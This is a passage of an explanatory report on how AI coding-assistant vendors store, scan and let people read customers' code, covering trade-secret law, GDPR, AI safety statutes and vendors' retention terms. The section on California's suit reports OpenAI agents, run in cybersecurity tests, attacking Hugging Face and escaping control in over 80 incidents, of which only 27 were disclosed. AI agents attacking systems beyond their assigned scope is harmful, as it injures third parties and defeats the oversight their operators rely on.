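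On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new life sciences research group and laboratory, and announced that Claude had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does, but it includes a long series of DNA repeats like those that led scientists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours, and Anthropic wrote that its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

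Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the team had not published this work but had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding."

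Mestre worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models, but he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He also thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

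There are good reasons to think Anthropic could have found the pattern independently. Earlier studies had already identified the central enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Bot Mutiny also notes that, according to Anthropic's technical report, the first search ran without human intervention, but in the second phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. That human direction fits Mestre's doubts about autonomy, but it falls far short of showing that anyone used his transcripts.

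To settle the matter, an outsider would need a record of who had opened Mestre's conversations, a list of the data used to train the model, and the full instructions given to the agents, all of which Anthropic controls. Mestre's evidence is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the two findings either. He has stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). A vendor can thus lose a customer's trust even if it has done nothing wrong.

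A zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement would have narrowed the dispute, since the vendor would have had no archive of conversations to search or use for training. The customer would still have had to trust the vendor to keep the agreement, which is why outside audits matter.

### How the harm grows with storage time and readers

Of these routes, only the preservation order clearly affected retained API traffic, which probably included code from assistants without ZDR. The order is documented to have extended storage, but not to have led to disclosure. The risk of a breach is inferred from leaks of other data, and the risk from a competing vendor is inferred from an unresolved dispute about biological research. There is evidence that staff have access and that governments have legal power to demand data, but not that either has used it on a customer's code.

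The amount of code at risk grows with the length of storage. Suppose that a vendor deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days but keeps flagged traffic for two years, or 730 days. If *V* is one day's traffic and *f* is the share that the vendor flags, then it eventually holds:

stored traffic = V × (30 + 700f)

If the vendor flags 1% of traffic, it holds the equivalent of 37 days of traffic. At 5%, it holds 65 days, more than twice what it would hold with no flags. These percentages are hypothetical, and volume overstates the amount of distinct code because assistants send the same files repeatedly. A single day's log may already contain much of what a team is working on, so the thirtieth day usually adds less new code than the second, though it can still add an old key or a part of the product that the team rarely touches.

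A leak becomes more likely as more people can read the code and as the vendor stores it for longer. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the code, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 0.08% with ten readers and 30 days of storage, and about 18% with 100 readers and two years. Reviewers usually see only samples, so the true figures should be lower, but the calculation shows why a vendor should limit both access and storage time.

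When a misuse classifier flags text, the vendor can store it for two years instead of 30 days, and human review often begins with a flag. Classifiers that look for hacking are also likely to flag legitimate security work, so the code that vendors keep longest and show to the most people may be the code that would help an attacker most.

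## What do trade-secret and data-protection law require when code is monitored?

If someone steals a company's code from a vendor's logs, the company can sue for trade-secret theft only if the code still legally counted as a trade secret. American and European law both require the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the terms under which a company sends code to a vendor affect its rights. Data-protection law limits how long vendors and employers may keep personal data in the same traffic and what they may use it for. Neither body of law forbids monitoring for misuse. The main AI safety laws of the EU and California encourage it, but they don't require vendors to keep ordinary coding traffic.

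### When code is a trade secret

The main federal statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Its definition, in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), covers all forms of technical and business information, including "programs, or codes". The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, divides the test into three parts:

- People who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
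- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) uses almost the same test. Under the directive, information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a program made largely of open-source parts can qualify as a trade secret if outsiders don't know how the company has combined them.

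Reasonable measures need not be perfect. In a case about software code, an American appeals court found that a company had adequately alleged such measures by citing its employees' confidentiality agreements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the court held that what is reasonable depends on the kind of secret and its context. The National Law Review notes that the agreements were enough "at the pleadings stage", so the case could go ahead, but the company might still have had to show more at trial.

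Sharing a secret under a duty of confidence doesn't normally end its protection, because a company usually has to show its secrets to employees and suppliers to use them. The recipient can't lawfully publish the information or use it for other purposes, so competitors still don't know it. Article 4 of the directive makes it unlawful to use or disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. The main issue for a company that uses a coding assistant is therefore whether the vendor owes it a duty of confidence.

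### The same bug fix on three accounts

Suppose the login code in the bug fix described earlier detects fraudulent logins with an unusual method that competitors would like to copy. A developer sends the same files to the same model through different accounts.

When a developer uses a personal consumer account, the developer has accepted the vendor's terms, but the employer has no contract with the vendor. The employer could argue that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the code secret if it had banned such accounts, blocked them on work machines and provided an approved tool. That argument would be weak if it knew that developers used them and did nothing. Even a careful employer would face the argument that the code stopped being a trade secret when it reached a company that had not promised to protect it.

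A vendor that keeps logs for 30 days on a business account has usually agreed to keep the customer's content confidential and not to train on it. Storing code under such a contract should not end its secrecy, just as storing it with a commercial hosting company doesn't. *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concludes that business terms reduce the risk if they prohibit training, restrict human review, impose confidentiality and give the customer rights to deletion and audits. A company using such an account should know who can read flagged code and whether those people owe the same duty of confidentiality as the vendor.

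A ZDR account gives the owner better evidence of care, because the vendor keeps fewer copies. But ZDR covers only storage, so the owner still needs the vendor to promise confidentiality for the code it processes. The statutes do not require the strictest protection available. A company could reasonably use 30-day logs for most of its software and ZDR for the fraud-detection method, although a defendant might ask why other valuable code received less protection.

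Trade-secret status therefore depends much more on whether the account is a consumer or business one than on whether data is stored for 30 days or not at all.

### What courts have decided about material given to AI tools

The leading rulings of 2025 and 2026 concern consumer chatbots or documents in lawsuits, so they apply only indirectly to source code sent under a business contract.

The ruling most directly about trade secrets is *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim by Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer and accused OpenAI of taking "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in ChatGPT. The court found that she had alleged no reasonable measures to keep them secret and had disclosed them to OpenAI, which owed her no duty of confidence. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but the court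 held that owning information doesn't make it secret. It also held that her consent to disclosure mattered even if the terms were not enforceable as a contract.

This reasoning applies readily to the developer's consumer account. An employer would have a better case than Trinidad if it could show that it had rules and technical controls, and it would more likely be suing a competitor than the vendor. But it might still lose trade-secret protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* reports that Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, pointed to a court's suggestion that the "property right is extinguished" when someone enters a secret into a public AI tool. If later courts apply this literally, the owner would lose protection against everyone, including a thief who had never used the tool.

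In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York case, Rakoff (2026) allowed prosecutors to use about 31 documents recording executive Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner had prepared possible defences to fraud charges and later shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, mainly because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to third parties.

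An article in the National Law Review argues that the decision has direct implications for trade secrets, which is plausible for consumer accounts but goes too far for business ones. Courts interpret attorney-client privilege narrowly, whereas trade-secret law allows companies to share information with suppliers under a duty of confidence. Rakoff also relied on the terms of a particular policy, so a contract that forbids training and limits disclosure would remove much of the basis for his conclusion. The decision does give ZDR some legal value. Rakoff quoted an earlier ruling that users have little privacy interest in chats that a platform "retains in the normal course of its business", and a judge who followed him might count storage as evidence against confidentiality.

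Other American judges have been more protective. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* describes *Warner v. Gilbarco* (February 2026), in which a Michigan judge held that a woman who represented herself had not lost protection for her litigation materials by using AI, because AI programs "are tools, not persons". This doesn't help a code owner much, because disclosure to anyone without a duty of confidence can end a trade secret, while litigation materials usually lose protection only when an opponent gets them or becomes much more likely to.

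Judge Fiona Lindsley of the UK's Upper Tribunal has taken the strictest view of consumer tools. She wrote that putting client documents into "open-source" tools such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, and contrasted these with "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. ChatGPT is not open source, and uploading a document to it doesn't make the document public. The barrister Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that the technical facts should change how lawyers read the ruling. The ruling does not bind the High Court but is likely to be persuasive, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Knowledge Collection* (2026). Taken literally, it would mean that a single upload to a consumer account destroys a trade secret. The contract is a better guide to confidentiality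 than the product's name, since vendors sell consumer and business versions under the same brand.

### Clients' code and export-controlled code

Software contractors often work on code that belongs to a client. A contractor who sends that code to a vendor may break a confidentiality agreement even if the code remains a trade secret, because such agreements commonly limit who may receive it.

A Colorado employment case shows what a court might consider adequate protection. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was using AI to prepare his case against his former employer, which had given him confidential documents. The court's confidentiality order covered trade secrets among other things. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, rejected the idea that sending information through another company's system ends all privacy. But she allowed the parties to put confidential material into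 an AI tool only if the provider's contract:

- prohibits it from storing or using the material to train or improve its model;
- prohibits disclosure to third parties unless this is essential to delivering the service, in which case they must accept equally strict duties; and
- lets the user have all of the material deleted on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell recognised that the terms would exclude most free and cheap AI tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

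The order does not require zero retention, so a 30-day log would not by itself violate it. Misuse monitoring could, because if the vendor keeps flagged text for two years, the user may be unable to have it deleted on request. Letting outside moderators read flagged text may also violate the order's limit on disclosure, because the service could arguably run without them. Morgan had proposed banning tools whose terms allowed human review of uploaded data, but the final order does not include that ban.

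In a footnote, Dominguez Braswell added that the original order, which did not mention AI, might already have prohibited sending confidential material to a provider that stores it in its own databases. Confidentiality agreements that predate coding assistants could likewise prohibit contractors from sending code to such a provider. A contractor who has promised to destroy every copy at the end of a project can't truthfully confirm having done so while the vendor's logs still contain the code.

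Even a well-drafted vendor contract can't satisfy some restrictions. Fredrikson contrasts the Colorado order with a July 2025 Minnesota order that barred the parties from putting confidential data into any generative AI platform. If a client imposes a similar ban, zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't help, because the contractor breaks the agreement by sending the code.

Export controls also apply, whatever the vendor promises about confidentiality. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain software and technology to other countries, and they treat releasing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Most commercial code needs no licence for most destinations, and published open-source code is largely exempt. But for controlled code, the company has to know where the vendor's servers are and who could read it.

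OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) shows why this can be difficult. It names Brazil, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates among the possible locations for its cloud providers, and some outside moderators work in the Philippines. It doesn't show where a particular customer's requests go. The US rules exempt data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but that doesn't help once a server or reviewer abroad has the readable code. Zero data retention (ZDR) can reduce storage and review, but it doesn't determine where the model runs.

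### Personal data in code and logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. Coding traffic identifies the developer through their account, and it may include colleagues' names and email addresses from the change history and customer details from error logs. The employer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use this data, and the vendor is normally the processor, which handles it on the employer's behalf.

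Purpose limitation is one of two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR that are especially relevant to monitoring. It requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. A vendor that keeps a log to investigate hacking can't simply reuse it for market research, and an employer that receives the log for security reasons can't simply use it to rank its developers.

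Under the storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The regulation does not specify a number of days, so whether 30 days is lawful depends on whether the organisation can justify keeping the data that long. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how much stored records improve detection, so a regulator would need to ask for their internal figures.

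The justification for keeping flagged code should also depend on what happened after it was flagged. A vendor has good reason to keep evidence of a confirmed attack for two years, since the attacker may return or a court case may follow. It has much less reason to keep a developer's code that long if a reviewer cleared it on the first day.

Article 28 requires a processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise, and to ensure that everyone with access to the data has a duty of confidentiality. The processor needs the controller's authorisation to use sub-processors, which are other companies that handle the data for it. It must also help the controller demonstrate compliance, including through audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. ZDR makes deletion simpler, but the other duties apply even to data that the vendor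 holds only in memory.

### Is a vendor that scans for misuse still a processor?

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that starts deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Misuse scanning raises this issue because the vendor scans partly for its own purposes (enforcing its usage policy, protecting third parties from attacks and avoiding liability), and the customer often can't switch the scanning off.

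The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor* (2021) that whether a company is a controller or a processor depends more on its actual role than on the label in its contract. A processor may choose technical details such as which software to use, but the controller must decide the "essential means", which include what data to process, how long to keep it and who may have access. A vendor that insists on storing prompts for 30 days and chooses who reads the flagged ones is making decisions that the guidelines assign to a controller.

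Vendors can also cite the guidelines in their favor, since these allow a processor to offer a standard, predefined service as long as it describes the processing in detail and the customer makes the final decision to approve it. A customer who signs a contract describing misuse scanning has arguably instructed the vendor to do it. The scanning also benefits the customer because it may reveal a stolen access key, and the GDPR makes both processors and controllers responsible for security.

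Vendors' own documents don't settle whether they scan customers' code as controllers or as processors. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed detecting misuse among the company's "legitimate interests", a legal ground on which controllers rely. But the policy did not apply to personal data that Anthropic handled as a processor, such as data in commercial customers' prompts, so it left Anthropic's role in scanning a business customer's code unclear. OpenAI lists its outside moderators as sub-processors, which implies that it regards their review of flagged content as processing on the customer's behalf.

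The same company can be a processor for one task and a controller for another, so a vendor's role probably depends on the operation. If it scans requests in memory as a documented part of a secure service, it has a reasonable claim to be a processor. If it stores the text for its own investigations, against the customer's preference and for a period it alone sets, it looks much more like a controller.

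As a controller, the vendor would need its own legal ground for the processing. If it relied on legitimate interests, it would have to show that the scanning was necessary and that the rights of the people in the data did not outweigh its interests. It would also have to inform those people unless an exception applied, which would be difficult when their names had only appeared in someone else's error log. The employer would need a legal ground for giving the data to another controller, and could no longer simply instruct the vendor to delete the data.

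A dispute over Microsoft 365 shows how regulators may approach such cases. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the European Commission had broken those institutions' data-protection rules, partly because its contract did not specify clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect and for which purposes. The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft made changes, including tighter limits on those purposes. The case suggests that a customer's contract should specify what the vendor scans for, what it keeps and for how long, although the case itself was not about misuse scanning.

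### Developers as monitored employees

A record of coding sessions can reveal how a developer works, including when they started, how often they needed help, which mistakes they made and what private questions they asked. The employer therefore has duties to its staff even when the vendor does all the monitoring, because the employer chose the tool and required or allowed staff to use it.

European regulators don't usually accept consent as a legal basis for monitoring employees. In its 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, the European Data Protection Board's predecessor, said employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. It said employers should instead rely on another legal ground, tell staff about the monitoring and keep it proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), which concerned a man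 dismissed after his employer read private messages on an account he had opened for work. The court required national courts to consider whether the employer had given advance notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

National law may add conditions. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a coding assistant with searchable transcripts could well count as such technology. Employers in the United States have more freedom to monitor their own systems, although some states require notice. New York requires private employers that monitor electronic communications to notify new staff in writing.

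Employers may have strong reasons to look at these records. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes a complaint by the hospitality company Dorsia against a former senior engineer. Dorsia alleges that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a competitor, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. Under the European rules, an employer could more easily justify searching one engineer's sessions after a specific suspicion than routinely reading everyone's. It would also need a reason to keep transcripts for six years, Anthropic's default.

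A vendor's misuse flag could harm a developer's career. If the vendor tells an employer that an account appears to have been used for hacking, the employer may discipline someone who was only testing the company's own defences. A fair procedure would let the developer explain the work before anyone treated the flag as evidence of misconduct.

### What AI safety laws require vendors to monitor

The EU AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft or attack, and track and report serious incidents. The risks include those from how people use a model, so a provider must keep paying attention to them after release. But the article does not require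 it to read, scan or store every customer's prompts.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps providers show compliance, is more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assessing systemic risks, including offensive hacking, and to monitoring models after release. Its examples of safety measures include filtering and monitoring inputs and outputs. Its examples of monitoring after release include user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving logging. Signatories can choose among these methods, and the reference to privacy would favour a design that stores less text.

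The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a vendor that stores personal data to meet its safety duties would still have to show that it needs each kind of record.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. All covered developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

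SB 53 can make a company's promises about monitoring its customers enforceable, though it does not specify how the company should monitor them. If a company's published framework commits it to cross-session monitoring, dropping that monitoring without changing the framework could break the law. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their monitoring commitments, and perhaps to make fewer of them.

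The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the hacking described earlier. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A criminal's use of a coding assistant to rob 17 organisations would probably not meet either condition.

### California's suit against OpenAI

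Vendors also face liability under older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been running the agents in cybersecurity tests.

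Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that the suit targeted something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

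The suit brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. The state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of unlawfully obtained money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The orders could matter more than the penalties.

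As reported, the case concerns OpenAI's own tests, not its customers' coding traffic, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. A ruling against OpenAI would not require any vendor to store customers' prompts, but it could make vendors more cautious. If a court accepts that inadequate monitoring of dangerous AI agents is an unfair business practice, someone may later make the same argument about agents that customers control. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the machines in its own tests, while a customer's misuse involves the customer's decisions.

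The dispute over evidence may also encourage vendors to keep records. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other limited material. A vendor that expects to explain an incident to investigators will want detailed logs, which could help it show that it acted responsibly but could also reveal that it missed warnings.

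### Does any law require vendors to keep coding traffic?

None of the laws described above requires vendors to keep the prompts and outputs of ordinary coding sessions. Some require or encourage other records.

| Law or code | Closest duty | Must the vendor store ordinary coding traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law in the US and EU | The owner takes reasonable measures to protect secrets | No; extra copies add risk |
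| GDPR | Keep personal data no longer than necessary | No; it limits storage |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Track and report serious incidents | No |
| EU code of practice | Monitor models after release, with logging as one possible method | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep automatic event logs for at least six months | No, as ordinary coding assistants don't fall into this category |
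| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework and report critical incidents | Only if the framework promises it |

The AI Act's six-month rule comes closest to a general duty to keep logs. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The logs must record how the system operated but need not include the full text of every exchange. A coding assistant could count as high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate developers' performance.

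A court can order a vendor to preserve data for a particular case, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. Without such an order, a vendor that stores all coding traffic for 30 days is following its own policy, so it can't justify the storage under the GDPR as a legal requirement.

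## What do vendors promise about customers' code, and what are the exceptions?

No law sets how long a vendor keeps ordinary coding traffic, so the period depends on the vendor's terms and whatever the customer negotiates. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise business customers that they will store data for about 30 days by default, won't train on it without permission, and will provide zero data retention (ZDR) to customers they approve. Their exceptions differ most when a safety classifier flags a session. Anthropic may then keep the text for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. OpenAI's ordinary ZDR terms list no such exception for text.

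### The terms side by side

Vendors revise their terms every few months, so each row of the table gives a date. The oldest terms, from AWS's *Data retention*, cover Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models. The Google and Microsoft rows cover only those companies' resale of Claude.

| Vendor or reseller | Default retention | Who may read content | What ZDR doesn't cover | What the vendor keeps under ZDR | Who qualifies for ZDR |
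|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for Covered Models | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Covered Models by default, stored files, batches, code run on Anthropic's servers, the web console | Classifier results; flagged text for up to two years | Approved business customers, one organisation at a time |
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Up to 30 days | OpenAI staff and contracted moderators, for flagged samples | Stored conversations, files, batches, fine-tuning, hosted agents | Metadata such as classifier outputs; images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse | Approved customers who accept extra requirements |
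| AWS, for Bedrock (June 2026) | Depends on the model | AWS; also Anthropic for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that require retention, which AWS blocks | No prompts or outputs | Any account, for models that allow it; otherwise by approval |
| Google Cloud, for Claude (November 2026) | Anthropic's terms or Google's, depending on the version | As set by those terms | Covered Models by default | As set by those terms | On request to Anthropic for the version it manages |
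| Microsoft Foundry, for Claude (November 2026) | Anthropic's terms | As for Anthropic | Covered Models by default | As for Anthropic | Configured for each Azure subscription |

The 30 days can be a maximum or a minimum. Anthropic deletes ordinary API traffic within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* For Covered Models, which Anthropic treats as riskier, *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days. OpenAI may keep its logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

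Anthropic's own pages can also seem inconsistent about retention. Its API documentation states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, but it also refers customers without a special arrangement to the general policy, which allows 30 days of retention. A company without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement should assume that Anthropic stores its code for 30 days.

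### OpenAI's six arrangements

By default, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log for 30 days. It may also store application state, the data a feature needs to work. The Responses API, its main interface for building agents, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer's software turns this off.

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and responses from the abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, but it does not affect application state. A company with Modified Abuse Monitoring could therefore still have weeks of coding sessions stored on OpenAI's servers if its tool maker never changed the default setting.

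ZDR removes the same content from the logs and also overrides that setting. If a tool asks the Responses API to store a response, OpenAI's servers act as if it had asked them not to. Administrators can apply ZDR to the whole organisation or to single projects, and can switch it off for a project. Anyone checking whether ZDR protects a particular codebase therefore has to look at the project's setting as well as the company's contract.

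Customers with either arrangement take on some of the oversight that OpenAI gives up, becoming responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

ZDR with Private Safety Processing (PSP) adds automated checks across interactions. The customer must set up storage it controls and meet other technical requirements.

Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. OpenAI's terms for one of its newer interfaces mention keeping "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated review under this arrangement, which suggests that OpenAI may not keep everything. The terms apply the same policy to the Responses API.

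Safety Retention, the last of the six, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and lets people read it. It doesn't change how OpenAI handles the customer's other traffic.

Customers apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, but OpenAI decides when to impose Private Retention or Safety Retention. The customer's work determines which kind of retention exposes more. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI might store very little text from a payroll company whose code rarely triggers a flag. A security company that writes exploits to test its own products could trigger many flags, and OpenAI's reviewers could read its most sensitive work. That company would probably prefer Private Retention, even if OpenAI stored more of its code.

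### Features that store code despite ZDR

A company with a ZDR agreement can still end up storing code with the vendor if it uses a feature that ZDR doesn't cover. In the bug fix described earlier, the assistant ran the tests on the developer's machine, which Anthropic allows under ZDR. If a tool ran the same tests in Anthropic's code execution service, Anthropic could keep data from that service for up to 30 days.

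Other Anthropic features outside ZDR include:

- batch processing, which handles many requests in the background and keeps them for 29 days;
- file storage, which lasts until the customer deletes the file or it reaches an expiry date that the customer has set;
- Anthropic's connector to outside tools, which follows the standard retention policy.

Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block features that their zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement doesn't cover. Unless a feature's documentation states otherwise, the request succeeds without an error message, and ZDR doesn't apply to the data.

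Upgrading a tool can also make it ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Newer versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools filter results by running code, which makes them ineligible by default unless the developer turns the filtering off in a setting. A team that upgrades for better search results could miss the change in data storage.

OpenAI has similar gaps. It keeps stored conversations and objects from its older Assistants interface until someone deletes them. The Responses API is eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), but its background mode stores a response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. OpenAI's hosted containers also hold files while the containers are active.

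Both companies exclude from their promises any data that a session sends to third parties. Sessions often send this data through MCP servers, programs that connect an assistant to services such as a bug tracker or a database. Each server's operator sets its own retention rules.

OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any flagged image for human review, even under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention. A footnote in OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. Source code sent as text isn't affected, but developers also send assistants screenshots. If the classifier wrongly flagged a screenshot of an unreleased product, a reviewer could see it.

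### Anthropic's exceptions for law and misuse

According to Anthropic, its zero-data-retention agreements let it store inputs and outputs where it needs them "to comply with law or combat misuse or harm". The misuse exception is likely to matter more to companies that do security work. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, it may keep the session's inputs and outputs before anyone has confirmed a violation. An assistant resends the conversation with each request, so a flagged request may contain every file the assistant has read so far.

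If a classifier flags a penetration tester's session on 1 December 2026, Anthropic may keep the text until December 2028. Under its standard commercial terms, it may keep the classification scores for up to seven years, until December 2033. Those terms do not promise earlier deletion if a reviewer decides the work was legitimate.

Anthropic's description of ZDR gives no time limit for keeping classifier results from ZDR customers' unflagged sessions. The seven-year limit in the standard terms applies to flagged chats, so it doesn't settle how long Anthropic keeps these other scores. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that it kept safety scores for seven years "for all products", but the current wording is narrower. A customer who wants a limit on scores from unflagged sessions could ask for one in the contract.

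A score contains no source code, but thousands of scores could show when a company was doing security research and how much it was doing. Trade-secret law could protect that information too.

Customers can also extend storage by sending feedback. If a developer uses Claude Code's feedback command, Anthropic receives a copy of the full conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years (Anthropic's terms as of May 2026). An employer can disable the command.

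### One request through four parties

When a tool maker buys access to another company's model, the model vendor makes promises to the tool maker, and the tool maker makes promises to the employer, who may have a contract only with the tool maker. Customers of Cursor or GitHub Copilot, for example, need to know what both the tool maker and the model vendor store.

Suppose the developer fixing the login bug uses a tool from a small company that sends requests to Claude through its own Amazon Bedrock account.

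| Who handles the code | What governs storage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's machine | The employer's settings | A session transcript, if the tool saves one |
| The tool maker | Its contract with the employer | Session history, a search index or support records |
| AWS | Its contract with the tool maker, and the tool maker's settings | Nothing in zero-retention mode; otherwise it depends on the model |
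| Anthropic | AWS's terms, and the tool maker's settings | Nothing, unless the model requires sharing |

The employer can't control the AWS settings because they belong to the tool maker. AWS checks the project's setting first, then the account's, then the model's default. The tool maker might set its account to zero retention but allow sharing in one project to offer Claude Fable 5. Under AWS's terms of June 2026, if the developer chose Fable 5 from the tool's menu, Anthropic would receive the login code and keep it for up to 30 days. If the developer chose the older Claude Opus 4.8 in the same project, AWS might keep the code but would not give it to Anthropic, although the tool could look exactly the same in both cases.

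Under later terms from Anthropic, however, retained data from Bedrock stays within AWS. AWS may have changed its system after June. The tool maker should confirm with AWS which arrangement applies before promising the employer anything, because that determines whether one company or two hold the code.

Unless someone deletes it earlier, the code remains in storage for as long as the party that keeps it longest:

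longest storage time = max(tool maker, cloud provider, model vendor)

If the tool maker keeps session history for 90 days, the customer's code is retained for 90 days even if the other two vendors keep nothing. A tool maker that advertises "zero-retention models" may be describing the models accurately but still keep its own copy of the code.

Some companies try to manage these promises automatically. Tangle runs a gateway that passes requests to model providers. In April 2026, Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* listed 13 providers as verified for ZDR, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. The gateway sends ZDR requests only to listed providers. It excludes LiteLLM, the open-source tool involved in the Mercor breach, because Tangle can't control where LiteLLM sends a request next.

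This is a sensible precaution, but choosing an approved provider isn't enough, because Anthropic grants ZDR to particular organisations. Listing Anthropic as a ZDR provider protects a request only if the account behind it has the agreement. Tangle also lets customers use their own keys, and a customer whose Anthropic organisation lacks ZDR would presumably get standard retention.

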